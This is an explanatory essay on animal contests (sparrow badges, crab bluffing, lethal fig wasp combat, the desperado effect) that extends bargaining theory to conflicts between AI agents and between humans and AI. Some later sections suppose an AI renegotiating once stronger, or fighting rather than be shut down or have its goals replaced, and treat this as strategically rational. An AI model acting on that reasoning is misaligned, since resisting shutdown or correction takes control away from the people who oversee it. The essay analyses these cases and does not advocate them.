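The published literature also seemed to be biased. Published studies showed a medium-sized effect on average, while the unpublished data showed almost none. The published effects had also shrunk over the years, and the most recent were indistinguishable from zero. A standard statistical test for missing studies found no sign of them, but Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues argue that there were too few results for the test to work well. Nobody had ever tested some of the unpublished data for a link with bib size, so not all of it had been withheld because the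 results were disappointing.

The weak link between bib and rank could mean that many sparrows wear the badge dishonestly, or that the bib has nothing to do with status. Rivals should give way to a large bib in the first case and ignore it in the second. The meta-analysis cannot distinguish between the two because it measured how well bibs predict rank, not how other sparrows respond to them. An experiment like the one on wasps, which changes the marking but not the animal's strength, is better suited to the question.

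### How much deception persists

A bluff is worthwhile if it works often enough to make up for the harm done when a rival tests it. An animal that can escape quickly after a failed bluff suffers less harm, so it can be caught often and still benefit from bluffing.

More frequent testing discourages bluffing when animals can choose whether to bluff, as mantis shrimps do when they threaten. But a crab does not choose to have a weak claw. Accidents and predators largely determine how many males need a new claw, so regenerated claws may stay too rare to be worth testing for, however much the deception benefits the crab. Dawkins and Guilford similarly pointed out that the length of the moult limits how many mantis shrimps can be bluffing at any time.

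Rivals can also make their tests more effective. *Fighting with an unreliable weapon* reports that in the fiddler crab *U. lactea*, males with regenerated claws won 41.7 per cent of contests against males with original claws. The males with original claws tended to choose opponents whose large claw was on the same side as their own, which lets the two claws lock together firmly. They persisted even against larger opponents. They won 42.9 per cent of their contests against males whose regenerated claws were longer than their own, and one evicted a burrow owner whose claw was 42.7 per cent longer.

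A University of Queensland news release (2012) describes research by Bywater and Wilson, who found that male fiddler crabs in populations with few other males had large but relatively weak claws. The researchers' explanation is that these males can get away with weak claws because they seldom have to fight. The harm from being caught with a weak claw may also affect how often crabs shed a claw. Reaney and colleagues suggest that male *U. mjoebergi* suffer more from having a regenerated claw than male *U. annulipes* do and are therefore more reluctant to shed the original, which would help explain why so few of them have a weak one.

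## Fig wasps: fighting to the death when losing leaves nothing

Many male fig wasps develop inside a fig, compete for the females in it and usually die there. A male that gives way may therefore never mate, whereas a fiddler crab that loses its burrow can look for another one.

A fig is a cluster of flowers enclosed in a fleshy wall. In *Mating strategies and aggressive combat in wingless neotropical fig wasp males*, Santinelo Pereira and do Prado explain that pollinating females crawl inside to lay their eggs, while females of non-pollinating species often lay theirs through the wall. The larvae develop in swellings called galls. In many species, the males are wingless and search the inside of the fig for females. When a male finds a female still in her gall, he bites a hole to reach her. After mating, the females fly away.

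*Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* reports deadly fights between male worms that breed inside a dead insect. It lists conditions that favour fatal fighting: the animals have little chance of reproducing later, the resource is concentrated in one place, and the rivals cannot leave it. Fig wasps often meet all these conditions. Males of some species use large jaws to sever their rivals' limbs and heads.

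### Injuries and deaths

Bean and Cook (2001), in *Male mating tactics and lethal combat in the nonpollinating fig wasp*, found that about 25 per cent of male *Sycoscapter australis* suffered fatal injuries while competing for mates. Far fewer red deer stags on Rum suffer even a permanent injury in a rut. Contrary to the usual assumption about wingless males, 17 per cent of the wasps left the fig, so some may have been able to mate elsewhere.

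Bean and Cook measured 349 males and found that the largest mandibles were seven times the size of the smallest, yet small and large males had similar levels of injury. This does not show whether males assessed their rivals, because small males may have fought as readily as large ones, or they may have fought less often and suffered more in each fight.

Moore, Obbard and colleagues (2008), in *Fighting strategies in two species of fig wasp*, looked for assessment directly. They cut open figs from around Brisbane, Australia, watched the males under a microscope, and recorded fights in two species, which they labelled *Sycoscapter* sp. A and *Philotrypesis* sp. B.

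| | *Sycoscapter* sp. A | *Philotrypesis* sp. B |
|---|---|---|
| Fights observed | 18 | 36 |
| Average length | 27 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Fights won by the male with longer mandibles | 14 (78%) | 23 (64%) |
| Losers with any injury | 13 (72%) | 8 (22%) |
| Losers with life-threatening injuries | 8 (44%) | 4 (11%) |
| Winners with any injury | 0 | 1 |

### Whether males assess each other

Mandible length helped predict the winner in both species, so a male could have used it to judge his chances. But in *Sycoscapter* sp. A, the pairs that fought were no more evenly matched than random pairs from the same fig. They would be expected to be more evenly matched if males had judged their chances this way and left when outmatched.

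Fights lasted longer when the loser was larger, but the winner's size had no detectable effect. Moore and colleagues concluded that the males did not assess each other before or during fights, and that each loser retreated when he reached his own limit of time and energy. However, the comparison with random pairs used only 12 fights, and a sample of 18 fights could easily fail to reveal a moderate effect of the winner's size.

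Moore and colleagues also ruled out the cumulative assessment model. They reasoned that, under this model, heavier damage should end a fight sooner, but they found that losers had more injuries after longer fights. This argument is weak because a loser with a higher limit would both last longer and suffer more damage. The lack of any clear effect of the winner's size is better evidence against the model.

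Males also fight opponents that are not competing for the same females. In *Fighting in fig wasps*, Cook, Reuter and colleagues used genetic tests to identify the males of three *Sycoscapter* species and found that about 20 per cent of fights were between males of different species. According to IFLScience, the males may fail to recognise their opponents, or it may be safer to strike first. Cook pointed out that it is hard to judge an enemy in a crowded, dark fig, and that the enemy may kill a male who stops to try.

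In *Philotrypesis* sp. B, Moore and colleagues found that males that fought were less evenly matched than random pairs, the opposite of what assessment usually predicts. The male that attacked first was more likely to win. The researchers suggest that males pick out weaker rivals and attack them to remove them from the competition. Only six of the 36 fights were over an identifiable chance to mate.

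A simple calculation shows why this might be worthwhile. Suppose n males would otherwise share the remaining females equally, and the loser of a fight dies. Killing one rival raises each survivor's share from 1/n to 1/(n − 1). If x is the attacker's chance of winning, attacking increases his expected share when

x > (n − 1)/n.

With three males in the fig, a male needs a better than two-thirds chance of winning to gain from a fight to the death, so he should attack a much weaker rival but leave an equal one alone. With ten males, he needs a chance of more than 90 per cent, because he shares the benefit of each death with more survivors. Theory therefore predicts such attacks where there are few competitors. But figs contained more males of *Philotrypesis* sp. B (3.2 on average) than of *Sycoscapter* sp. A (1.6).

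Uneven fights can also occur without assessment. Cook and Bean (2006), in *Cryptic male dimorphism and fighting in a fig wasp*, studied 440 males and 62 fighting pairs of an undescribed *Philotrypesis* species. They found two types of male, an aggressive type with larger mandibles for its head size and a passive type. Only 22 per cent of males were aggressive, but 45 per cent of these fought, compared with 16 per cent of passive males, so aggressive males made up about 44 per cent of fighters. Most fights were between the two types, so the rivals usually had unequal mandibles even if neither male had compared them.

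Moore and colleagues excluded small males that rarely fight from their random pairs. But Cook and Bean's two types overlapped considerably in body size, so excluding males by size would not separate types like these. The evidence that *Philotrypesis* sp. B males choose weaker victims is therefore only suggestive.

### The fatal fighting model

In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar, who developed the sequential assessment model, used another model to explain why such dangerous fights evolve. It compares the value of the prize with the reproductive success an animal can expect in the rest of its life. When the prize is worth at least as much as that future, contestants fight on to the point of severe injury, because a loser that dies gives up little future reproduction compared with what it might have won.

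The withdrawal rule from the hawk-dove game illustrates this if the loser forfeits its whole future, F, instead of suffering an injury, C. Against a rival that is certain to fight, an animal should then fight when its chance of winning satisfies

x > F/(V + F).

For a prize worth V = 10, the thresholds are as follows.

| Value of the future, F | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 33% |
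| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 100 | 91% |

When F is greater than V, each animal needs a better than even chance of winning to gain by fighting. Two rivals cannot both have that, so if they know the odds, at least one should leave. When F is less than V, both may have reason to fight. At F = 1, a male with a 20 per cent chance of winning gains 1.2 on average by fighting instead of leaving, and his rival gains 7.8, so both do better to fight even if they know the odds exactly.

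When yielding is worth almost nothing, accurate prediction therefore prevents a fight only if the weaker animal's chance of winning is below the threshold. At F = 1, the odds against that animal must be worse than about ten to one.

An injury during the fight can make retreat even less attractive. Suppose two equal rivals begin with F = 10, so each is at the threshold of 50 per cent. If a wound reduces one male's F to 2, his threshold falls to 17 per cent, provided he could still mate if he won. He may then have reason to continue even though the wound has also reduced his chance of winning.

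The calculation exaggerates the danger when some losers survive. In *Sycoscapter* sp. A, 44 per cent of losers had life-threatening injuries. If all those injuries were fatal and other injuries did no lasting harm, a loser would lose 0.44F on average, and the threshold at V = 10 and F = 1 would fall from 9 to about 4 per cent. Many losers still retreated before they were badly hurt, so survival must have been worth something to them once they were losing. Only five of the 18 fights were over an identifiable mating. Moore and colleagues suggest that males also fought for control of the central cavity, from which they could reach other females quickly.

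Males in another group of wasps seem to fight with little regard to the value of the female at stake. *Beyond sex allocation*, a review of mating in parasitoid wasps, describes *Melittobia australica*, in which most competing males die in fights. The males fought just as often and as hard over mated females as over more valuable virgin ones, and did not spare relatives. They fought harder when there were more rivals. The researchers propose that a male should fight every competitor he meets because he has so little time and so few chances to mate.

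### The desperado effect

Animals might avoid such fights if they followed a convention, such as "owner stays, intruder leaves". In the hawk-dove game, this convention is stable if C, the fitness lost in a defeat, exceeds V. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that C and V both depend on whether the rest of the population follows the convention.

Grafen measured V and C in expected offspring. V is the difference between winning and retreating, and C is the difference between retreating and losing a fight. Suppose that only animals with a territory can breed and that losing a fight is fatal. If nobody respects ownership, territories change hands often. A winner might then expect 4 more offspring, and an animal that retreats might expect 3, because it has a good chance of taking a territory later. Winning adds only 1 to what an animal can expect from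 retreating, while losing takes away all 3. An intruder should therefore fight only if its chance of winning exceeds 75 per cent, so the convention of respecting ownership looks stable at these values.

If the whole population adopts the convention, the values of winning and retreating both change. Owners keep their territories for much longer, so a winner might expect 10 offspring. An intruder that retreats can breed only if it finds a vacant territory, so it might expect 0.5.

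| | Ownership not respected | Ownership respected |
|---|---|---|
| Expected offspring after winning | 4 | 10 |
| Expected offspring after retreating | 3 | 0.5 |
| Value of winning, V | 1 | 9.5 |
| Cost of losing, C | 3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of winning needed to fight | 75% | 5% |

As vacant territories become rarer, C approaches zero. An intruder then has much to gain and almost nothing to lose by fighting, so one that breaks the convention will leave more offspring on average than one that obeys it. Grafen called this the desperado effect. It occurs only when territories last, animals need one to breed, and vacancies are rare.

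An intruder with no other prospect of breeding should fight even when its chance of winning is small, so better information about strength does not prevent the fight. Owners may be stronger on average, but Grafen concluded that an owner facing such an intruder has to fight to keep its territory, because displaying its superior strength is not enough.

The same reasoning applies to any convention that creates a class of permanent losers. Grafen called the differences behind such conventions divisive asymmetries. If the smaller animal always gives way and adults do not grow, the smallest adult will lose every dispute, and when only winners breed, it has no reason to follow the convention. A rule that favours the young is also divisive, but one that favours the old is not, because a young animal that gives way can expect to win when it is older.

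Conventions can still settle less important disputes. Male lions may respect each other's possession of a single female in heat, for instance, because each can expect other chances to mate. Speckled wood butterflies compete for short-lived patches of sunlight, and new ones keep forming, so an intruder loses little by moving on.

Apparent respect for ownership can also be misleading. An animal looking for a territory may visit many to find one that is vacant or has a weak owner, and retreat from most of the owners it meets. An observer would record a long series of victories for owners, even if the intruder eventually fights for a territory.

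Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) showed in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* that the desperado effect need not destroy respect for ownership completely. In their model, animals without a territory can challenge owners or wait for a vacancy. If many challenge, some die, which leaves fewer competitors for each vacancy. Waiting then becomes more worthwhile, and the population may settle where intruders challenge only some of the time.

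Kokko and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and rates of encountering territories. Each population began with every animal fighting. In 398 cases the population stayed that way, and in 592 it evolved full or partial respect for owners. In the other 10, owners gave way to intruders. These numbers depend on the range of conditions the researchers chose, so they do not show how common each outcome is in nature. Constant fighting was stable when animals without territories died quickly, they seldom found one, and owners lived long. The first two conditions resemble a male wasp's position in a fig, although the model describes lasting territories.

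Differences in strength made intruders more cautious in the model. In one example, intruders challenged owners in about 40 per cent of encounters when all animals were equally strong, and in about 23 per cent when half were born strong and always beat weak ones. Strong animals became overrepresented among owners, so an intruder could expect worse odds of winning even though it knew nothing about the owner it met.

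### Assessment despite high stakes

Assessment can still occur when stakes are high. *Male morphology and dishonest signalling in a fig wasp* (Moore, Obbard and colleagues, 2009) presents evidence of it in *Philotrypesis* sp. A, which lives in the same kind of fig as the two species in the 2008 study. Males seem to judge a rival by how wide he can open his mandibles, and they retreat if they are unlikely to win.

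Some males appear to bluff. About 18 per cent of males are of an atypical type with long mandibles for their body size. They fight less often than typical males of the same size and mate more, probably because more rivals retreat from them. But they are less likely to win than typical males with the same advantage in mandible length, and they suffer more injuries. Such bluffing could not work if rivals never assessed each other.

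Males of *Idarnes*, a group of fig wasps in the Americas, also display to each other before fighting. *Recognition Of Competitive Asymmetries Reduces The Severity Of Fighting* (Santinelo Pereira and Do Prado, 2005) found that these males generally had less severe injuries than males of other species with similar bodies and future chances to mate. Assessment may not be the only reason, because *Idarnes* males also shelter in empty galls and mate inside the females' galls, where they may be harder for rivals to attack. A male that can retreat to safety and still mate later has more to gain by yielding.

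Moore and colleagues asked whether the number of females could explain why species differ. Enquist and Leimar's model predicts that animals will fight without assessment when the prize is very valuable compared with the future, and will assess and retreat when it is less valuable. The table gives average numbers per fig from the 2008 study and the number of females per male calculated from those averages.

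| Species | Females | Males | Females per male | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycoscapter* sp. A | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 | Fight without assessment |
| *Philotrypesis* sp. A | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | Assess and retreat |
| *Philotrypesis* sp. B | 7.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | Assess and attack weaker rivals |
| *Idarnes* sp. 1 | 16.3 | 5.2 | 3.1 | Assess and retreat |
| *Idarnes* sp. 2 | 14.3 | 6.9 | 2.1 | Assess and retreat |
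| *Idarnes* sp. 3 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 1.0 | Assess and retreat |

As the model predicts, the species without assessment has the fewest females per fig, but only slightly fewer than *Philotrypesis* sp. A, whose males do assess. A male's prospects also depend on how many rivals share the females. By that measure, *Idarnes* sp. 3 males have the poorest prospects, yet they assess and retreat. Six species are too few to decide between the two measures, and the observations of *Idarnes* behaviour were not quantitative.

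*Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite* describes a broader comparison by Stuart West and colleagues, who did find less aggression between males in fig wasp species with a higher density of females. Aggression did not decline with relatedness, though it should have if males held back to spare their brothers.

The pollinating wasp *Pegoscapus tonduzi* fits this pattern. Santinelo Pereira and do Prado found about ten times as many of its offspring per fig as of either *Idarnes* species they compared it with, and no evidence that its males fought. With so many females available, a male may do better to mate repeatedly than to risk his life for one of them. But Greeff, Van Noort and colleagues (2003) reported in *Dispersal and fighting in male pollinating fig wasps* that some pollinating males do fight, so a species' way of life does not by itself determine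 whether its males fight.

Males that fight to the death may also assess how valuable a female is before fighting over her. *Lethal Male Combat of Anastatus japonicus* reports that males of this parasitoid wasp fought most aggressively over virgin females. A male that assesses females this way can avoid risking his life for one of little value to him, even without knowing his rival's strength.

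## Proposals that AI agents accept a predicted or simulated outcome

In online discussions about how future AI systems might bargain, some participants have proposed that AI agents settle disputes by predicted outcome, accepting the terms that a war between them would probably have produced. An animal that expects to lose a contest can only give way or fight anyway, whereas two AI agents might be able to sign an agreement that neither could break.

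The participant who proposed this argued that because war wastes resources, two agents fight only if they disagree about the likely result, in which case at least one is wrong. Sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely result and divide the resources in proportion to it. If they still wanted to fight, they could bind themselves to accept the result of a simulated war, or of a real war confined to 1 per cent of the universe. Both would expect to do better because they would avoid nearly all the destruction.

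Others replied that rational agents may still have reasons to fight. They cited the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in his 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states go to war when a negotiated settlement would leave both sides better off.

### The bargaining model of war

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (Delaney, 2025) explains Fearon's starting point with two imaginary countries. Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville in a war. If Weakville instead hands over 80 per cent of what Strongland could expect to win, both avoid the damage of fighting. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the same model to conflict between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power.

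Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting costs each side 10 whether it wins or loses. A then expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war, and B expects 30 − 10 = 20. Both therefore do better than fighting if they agree to give A between 60 and 80, which leaves B between 20 and 40.

In general, if the stake is V, A's chance of winning is p, and the costs to A and B are a and b, both sides prefer a share s for A when

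pV − a < s < pV + b.

The width of this range is a + b, the total cost of the war. A split of 70 to 30, which matches the odds, gives each side 10 more than it expects from fighting.

Goldstein's version assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of the resources. If it destroys 20 per cent, A expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 and B expects 24, so A's share can be anything from 56 to 76, a range again equal to the amount that war would destroy.

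### How disagreement about the odds prevents a deal

Both sides may prefer a settlement to war and still fail to find one, because each judges its chances for itself. Let A put its own chance of winning at p_A and B put its own at p_B. A will accept no less than p_A V − a, and B no less than p_B V − b. No division can satisfy both if these minimums add up to more than V, which happens when

p_A + p_B − 1 > (a + b)/V.

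A deal therefore fails when the two claimed chances add up to more than 1 plus the joint costs divided by the stake. In the example, that limit is 1 + 20/100, or 1.2. The table shows what happens as B's estimate varies if A puts its own chance at 0.7 and so insists on at least 60.

| B's estimate of its own chance | Least B will accept | Left for A | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 80 | Yes |
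| 0.4 | 30 | 70 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | Only just |
| 0.6 | 50 | 50 | No |

Two sides that moderately disagree about their chances of winning can still reach a deal, and the more destructive a war would be, the more they can disagree. If fighting cost each side 30, a deal would be possible as long as their claimed chances added up to no more than 1.6.

The table also shows why each side has a reason to bluff. If B puts its chance of winning at 0.3 but convinces A that it would fight rather than accept less than 40, it gets twice its true minimum. If B demands 50, A prefers war. Delaney describes reports that the Soviet Union once made its air force look larger by flying the same planes over a parade twice.

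A simulation that both sides trusted would replace two estimates with one. But if it cost them more than 20 in total, they would do no better than by fighting.

Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about the odds more often than human rivals do. Benchmark scores do not translate into a chance of winning a war, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. There has also been no such war for either side to learn from. He thinks the two sides could disagree even if both found victory equally hard to estimate, because they may analyse the same evidence differently and many humans may refuse to believe that an AI system could win.

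By this reasoning, two AI agents trained in similar ways might disagree less, though each could still have information that the other lacks. Delaney points out that satellites can show the size of a rival's data centre but not which algorithms it runs. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, including wargames, the closest thing in his paper to a simulated war. Delaney favours openness but warns that a country might become more willing to attack after learning how advanced its rival's AI is.

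### Prizes that cannot be divided

Most animal contests are over something that only one rival can hold. Suppose A and B dispute such a prize, again worth 100, with the same odds and the same losses from fighting. B still expects 20 from fighting, so it will not withdraw just because A is stronger. B would need something worth at least 20 in return, and A would give up as much as 40 to have the whole prize without fighting.

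They could instead draw lots, with a 70 per cent chance for A. B would then expect 30, more than the 20 it expects from war. But the loser has no reason to concede once the lots are drawn, as Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a 2022 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI). If B loses the draw, conceding leaves it with nothing, while fighting is still worth 20, so the lottery works only if B cannot go back on its promise.

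B would withdraw without an agreement if war were harmful enough. For example, if each side lost 35 by fighting, whoever won, B would expect 30 − 35 = −5 from a war. An animal that gives way to a stronger rival is usually in this position. A would then get the whole prize and would have little reason to sign a treaty that gave B a 30 per cent chance of it. A settlement that matches the odds is therefore most likely to attract both sides when the weaker one has a credible reason to fight.

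According to Delaney, Fearon thought indivisible prizes were a less convincing cause of war than private information or broken promises, because most disputes involve several issues and the parties can usually find a compromise.

### Advantages that lose their value when revealed

The main objection in the online discussions was that agents might not agree to share information. If they know so little about each other that they would rather fight than bargain, they may also prefer fighting to exchanging the information that would avert the war.

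Some advantages work only while they are secret. For example, if an agent proves that it has found a software flaw that would let it disable its rival's systems, the rival can repair the flaw. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on how AI agents can share private information, describes the same difficulty in business. An inventor has to show an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen the idea may be able to use it without paying. The paper argues that the problem is worse with AI agents, which can process and exploit information at scale.

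One suggested solution was a trusted third party that would study both sides' secrets and announce only the odds, but the odds also reveal information. Suppose Alice believes she is certain to win, and the third party says that Bob has a 50 per cent chance. She can conclude that he has a secret weapon, refuse to settle and search her systems until she finds the flaw it exploits.

The reply was that both sides could sign treaties before the simulation, with terms for every possible outcome. Alice would still learn about the weapon, but she would already owe Bob whatever it would have won him. Another participant asked why Alice would sign when she could instead offer terms based on her own estimate of the odds. If Bob accepted, she would get what she expected from the simulation, and if he refused, she would have reason to suspect a hidden weapon. Supporters answered that the third party could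 refuse to act unless both sides accepted terms for every outcome. Each side would then do at least as well as in a real war, if the simulation was accurate.

The sceptic tested this claim with a small game. Bob has a secret weapon half the time. The loser of a war gives the winner 20, and fighting also reduces the winner's payoff by 2 and the loser's by 10. If Bob has the weapon and Alice is unprepared, each has an even chance of winning. Otherwise Alice wins. She can prepare by finding and fixing the flaw the weapon exploits, which reduces her payoff by 3. Under arbitration, Bob gives Alice 20 if he has no weapon and nothing if he has one.

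If Bob always offers arbitration, Alice gains 10 on average by accepting and 20 − 2 − 3 = 15 by preparing and then fighting, so she refuses. The sceptic found 17 equilibria, or combinations of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own. All of them included war at least some of the time, but the sceptic acknowledged that other payoffs might lead to peace.

The result depends on timing, because the arbitrator predicts a war in which Alice is unprepared, but she can prepare before she fights. If she had to sign or refuse before she could prepare, and Bob would attack at once if she refused, she would average (18 − 6)/2 = 6 from war and 10 from arbitration, so she would sign. Signing before preparing therefore helps only if refusing gives neither side time to become stronger.

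### Sharing secrets under a binding promise

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, analysed a related problem in which proving one's strength also exposes a weakness. Country 1 offers to divide a territory, and Country 2 either accepts or goes to war. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2 is strong or weak, or which of two places is Country 2's weak point. Inspectors sent to check Country 2's strength would also discover its weak point.

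Here is a numerical example of why Country 2 might refuse an inspection. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by going to war. If Country 2 is strong, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning and will accept no less than 50. If it is weak, it has a 30 per cent chance and will accept no less than 20. If Country 1 thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that its rival is strong, it does best to offer 20. A weak rival accepts, leaving Country 1 with 80, while a strong one fights, leaving Country 1 with an expected 30. Country 1 therefore averages 70, compared with 50 if it made an offer that both types would accept. As a result, war breaks out whenever Country 2 is strong.

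A strong Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. Country 1 would then raise its offer to 50, which is no more than Country 2 already expects from war. Country 1 would also learn from the inspection where to strike. Suppose Country 1 would gain 10 and Country 2 would lose 15 if an attack hit the weak point, while Country 1 would lose 15 if it attacked the wrong place. Without an inspection, Country 1 would not attack, because it would have to guess where to strike and would lose 2.5 on average. After an inspection it would attack, and Country 2 would end up 15 worse off for having proved its strength, so Country 2 keeps the inspectors out.

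DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. Country 2 reveals its secrets only if Country 1 has bound itself to a fair division and promised not to use what it learns about the weak point. A split of 60 to Country 2 and 40 to Country 1 would then leave each 10 better off than war would. In their model, each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other side's device. If the devices match, they exchange information and carry out the agreement. If one side submits a different device, the other side keeps its secrets and punishes the side that deviated.

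DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any efficient settlement, meaning one that wastes nothing, as long as each side does at least as well as it could if the other tried to punish it. The result assumes that agents can verify disclosures and make unbreakable promises. They presented it as an upper limit on cooperation and noted in 2023 that existing systems lacked these abilities.

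Clifton suggests that AI agents could make copies of themselves, which would inspect each other and send back only the information needed for a deal. An agent would still have to verify that it had received a true copy of its rival.

He also gives three reasons why highly capable AI systems might fight anyway. An agent may not have time to design more transparent successors while its rivals are gaining power. AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another. Computation may also be limited, and the only way to learn how willing a complex rival is to fight may be to run simulations that need a lot of it. The last reason applies directly to the simulated war, which saves resources only if it uses fewer than a real one.

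### Promises that conflict or cannot last

Even an agreed forecast does not determine the terms of a settlement. If A and B both accept that A has a 70 per cent chance of winning, a settlement could give A anything from 60 to 80 units. A might think it fair to divide the 20 units saved by not fighting in proportion to strength, which would give it 60 + 14 = 74. B might think it fair to divide them equally, which would give A 70. If each has bound itself to fight rather than accept less than it considers fair, they will go to war and lose 20 units because of a 4-unit disagreement.

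*The Commitment Races problem* describes this danger with two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet years later, neither can back down from all-out war. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), models agents that may make commitments before they know each other's. If Alice insists on 50 per cent and Bob on 70 per cent, each does whatever it had planned to do if bargaining failed, which may be to fight. The model includes no private information, so a perfect forecast of the war would not remove the problem. Clifton suggests that the agents also promise to try another bargaining process before fighting if their demands turn out to be incompatible.

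An expected change in relative strength can also prevent a settlement. Suppose humans have a 70 per cent chance of beating an AI system now but only a 30 per cent chance in a few years, with the same stake and costs as before. They expect 60 from fighting now. A settlement at today's odds would give them 70, but the AI system could later demand new terms. Humans would then expect only 20 from war and could get no more than 40 in a settlement. Unless the AI system can bind itself not to reopen the agreement, humans do better to fight now. Goldstein expects such shifts because AI capabilities may grow quickly and unpredictably. Some agreements, such as one that let humans switch the AI system off, would themselves change the balance of power.

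The essay *Freeing Thucydides* (2026) proposes that rival states or AI systems could create the enforcer they lack by handing their weapons to a jointly built AI, which would follow fixed rules and punish anyone who broke the agreement. It compares this to the American states giving a federal government control over military power. The parties could inspect the AI's design and hold it in joint custody. Verification would only have to give them enough confidence to prefer the agreement to the alternative.

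A reader replied that rising stakes might instead make the fear of losing intolerable and lead to war before any agreement was ready. The essay acknowledges that one side may gain a decisive advantage first, and warns that a settlement would favour whoever held power at the time, perhaps permanently. Rivals that expect a share based on their strength therefore have a reason to arm before the settlement. In the example with a stake of 100, each additional percentage point in A's chance of winning raises its share by 1.

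### AI writers who draw on animal contests

Few of these writers mention animals. *Serious Games* (2025), a paper on games between humans and AI, is an exception. It notes that the war of attrition describes contests between insects and between territorial animals, and suggests using it to study competition for resources between humans and AI systems. Each side would have a limit on the losses it would accept, and repeated contests might lead to conventions about sharing. But in Maynard Smith's original war of attrition, contestants learn nothing from displays about who would win a fight, so the comparison is a better fit for AI systems that cannot predict the outcome than for those that settle by prediction.

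Biologists have studied how natural selection can favour spite, in which an animal accepts a loss to harm another. Clifton draws on this work to argue that training could also favour spite in AI agents if it selected those that scored highest relative to their opponents. An agent that gave up 2 points to make its rival lose 5 would improve its relative score by 3.

Spite makes settlement harder. Suppose A counts each unit B receives as a loss of half a unit to itself. With a stake of 100 and costs of 10, the smallest share A will accept rises from 60 to about 67, so the range of possible deals shrinks by a third. If A cared only about harming B, the range would disappear. *Freeing Thucydides* makes the same exception for agents that value each other's losses, but calls such agents unlikely.

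Robots that carry loads through narrow spaces often block one another. Some robotics researchers have borrowed more directly from animals by having these robots settle which gives way through a stylised contest based on animal displays. This improved the team's performance, but in early versions, choosing each robot's level of aggression at random worked as well as any other method. The contest does not have to identify which robot would win a fight, because robots on the same team only need to settle which one moves aside.

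### Comparing the animal cases with the proposal

None of these writers compares settling disputes by predicted outcome with particular animal contests. The comparisons below are inferences from the animal studies unless a source is named.

According to the Oxford University Press summary, an animal quits a contest when it estimates that it is likely to lose, so the contest can end without the two rivals agreeing on the odds. A treaty based on the odds, however, needs both sides to accept much the same forecast.

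Some animals show their strength in ways that are hard to fake. A small stag cannot produce the lowest formants of a large one, and a newly moulted mantis shrimp that bluffs with a display cannot deliver a hard blow. A simulated war has no such physical link to strength. It is only as accurate as its inputs, so an agent that exaggerates its resources may receive a larger share. AI agents might make up for this by inspecting each other's code, whereas a fiddler crab cannot see how much muscle is inside its rival's claw. But *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that inspecting a model does not reliably show how it will behave.

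Animals rarely lose strength by showing it. Roaring tires a stag, but a rival that hears him cannot make him smaller. An AI agent's strength may depend on a secret, such as a software flaw, that is much less useful once the rival knows about it. The nearest animal parallel is the mantis shrimp's threat display, because the animal cannot strike while it holds the pose. Even then, the rival does not learn how to defend itself against later blows. The studies of stags and toads therefore give little reason to expect agents to reveal strength that depends on secrecy.

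AI agents have an advantage over animals when the prize can be divided. They could split money, computing power or the use of a data centre in almost any proportion, whereas two stags cannot split control of a harem 70 to 30. Animals do sometimes share, and Hall and colleagues list sharing as one way they resolve conflicts, along with fighting, signalling and dominance. But in most of the contests that biologists study to understand assessment, the winner takes everything. These contests show that a weaker rival may leave with nothing, which is different from accepting a share that matches its chance of winning.

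What the loser keeps affects both kinds of settlement. In Science News, the biologist Mark Briffa said that the vast majority of animal fights end without injury. Male fig wasps trapped in a fig are an exception because they have no other chance to mate, whereas a stag that retreats may win a harem later. An AI agent that would keep 30 per cent of the resources is more like the stag. If it would instead be shut down or have its goals replaced, it has little to lose by fighting, much like the wasp or the animal without a territory in Grafen's desperado effect. Even 30 per cent may be worth little if the agent must also give up the means to defend that share.

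Animals do not need an enforcer when the loser expects to do worse by staying, as a weaker stag does. Some settlements between AI agents could work in the same way. If A expects 60 from fighting and B expects 20, both do better with a settlement that gives A 70 and B 30, so neither has a reason to break it as long as the odds and costs stay the same. A lottery for an indivisible prize does need enforcement, because the loser would rather fight than accept nothing. So does any settlement between agents whose relative strength may change. A stag that gave way early in the rut can return when his rival is exhausted, and an AI agent that accepted 30 may want to renegotiate once it has grown stronger.

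## Language models as contestants: how well they judge their own chances

A settlement by predicted outcome fails when the two sides together overestimate their chances of winning by too much. An AI agent that bargains this way therefore has to judge its own strength and its rival's fairly well, and lower its estimate of its chances when the evidence goes against it. Many current agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have had such models debate each other, predict their own success at programming, and play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. None of these experiments was designed to test a theory of animal contests, so the comparisons with animals are inferences.

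### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. Both sides wrote each speech at the same time, so neither saw its opponent's speech for that round before finishing its own. After every speech, each model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 to show how likely it thought it was to win.

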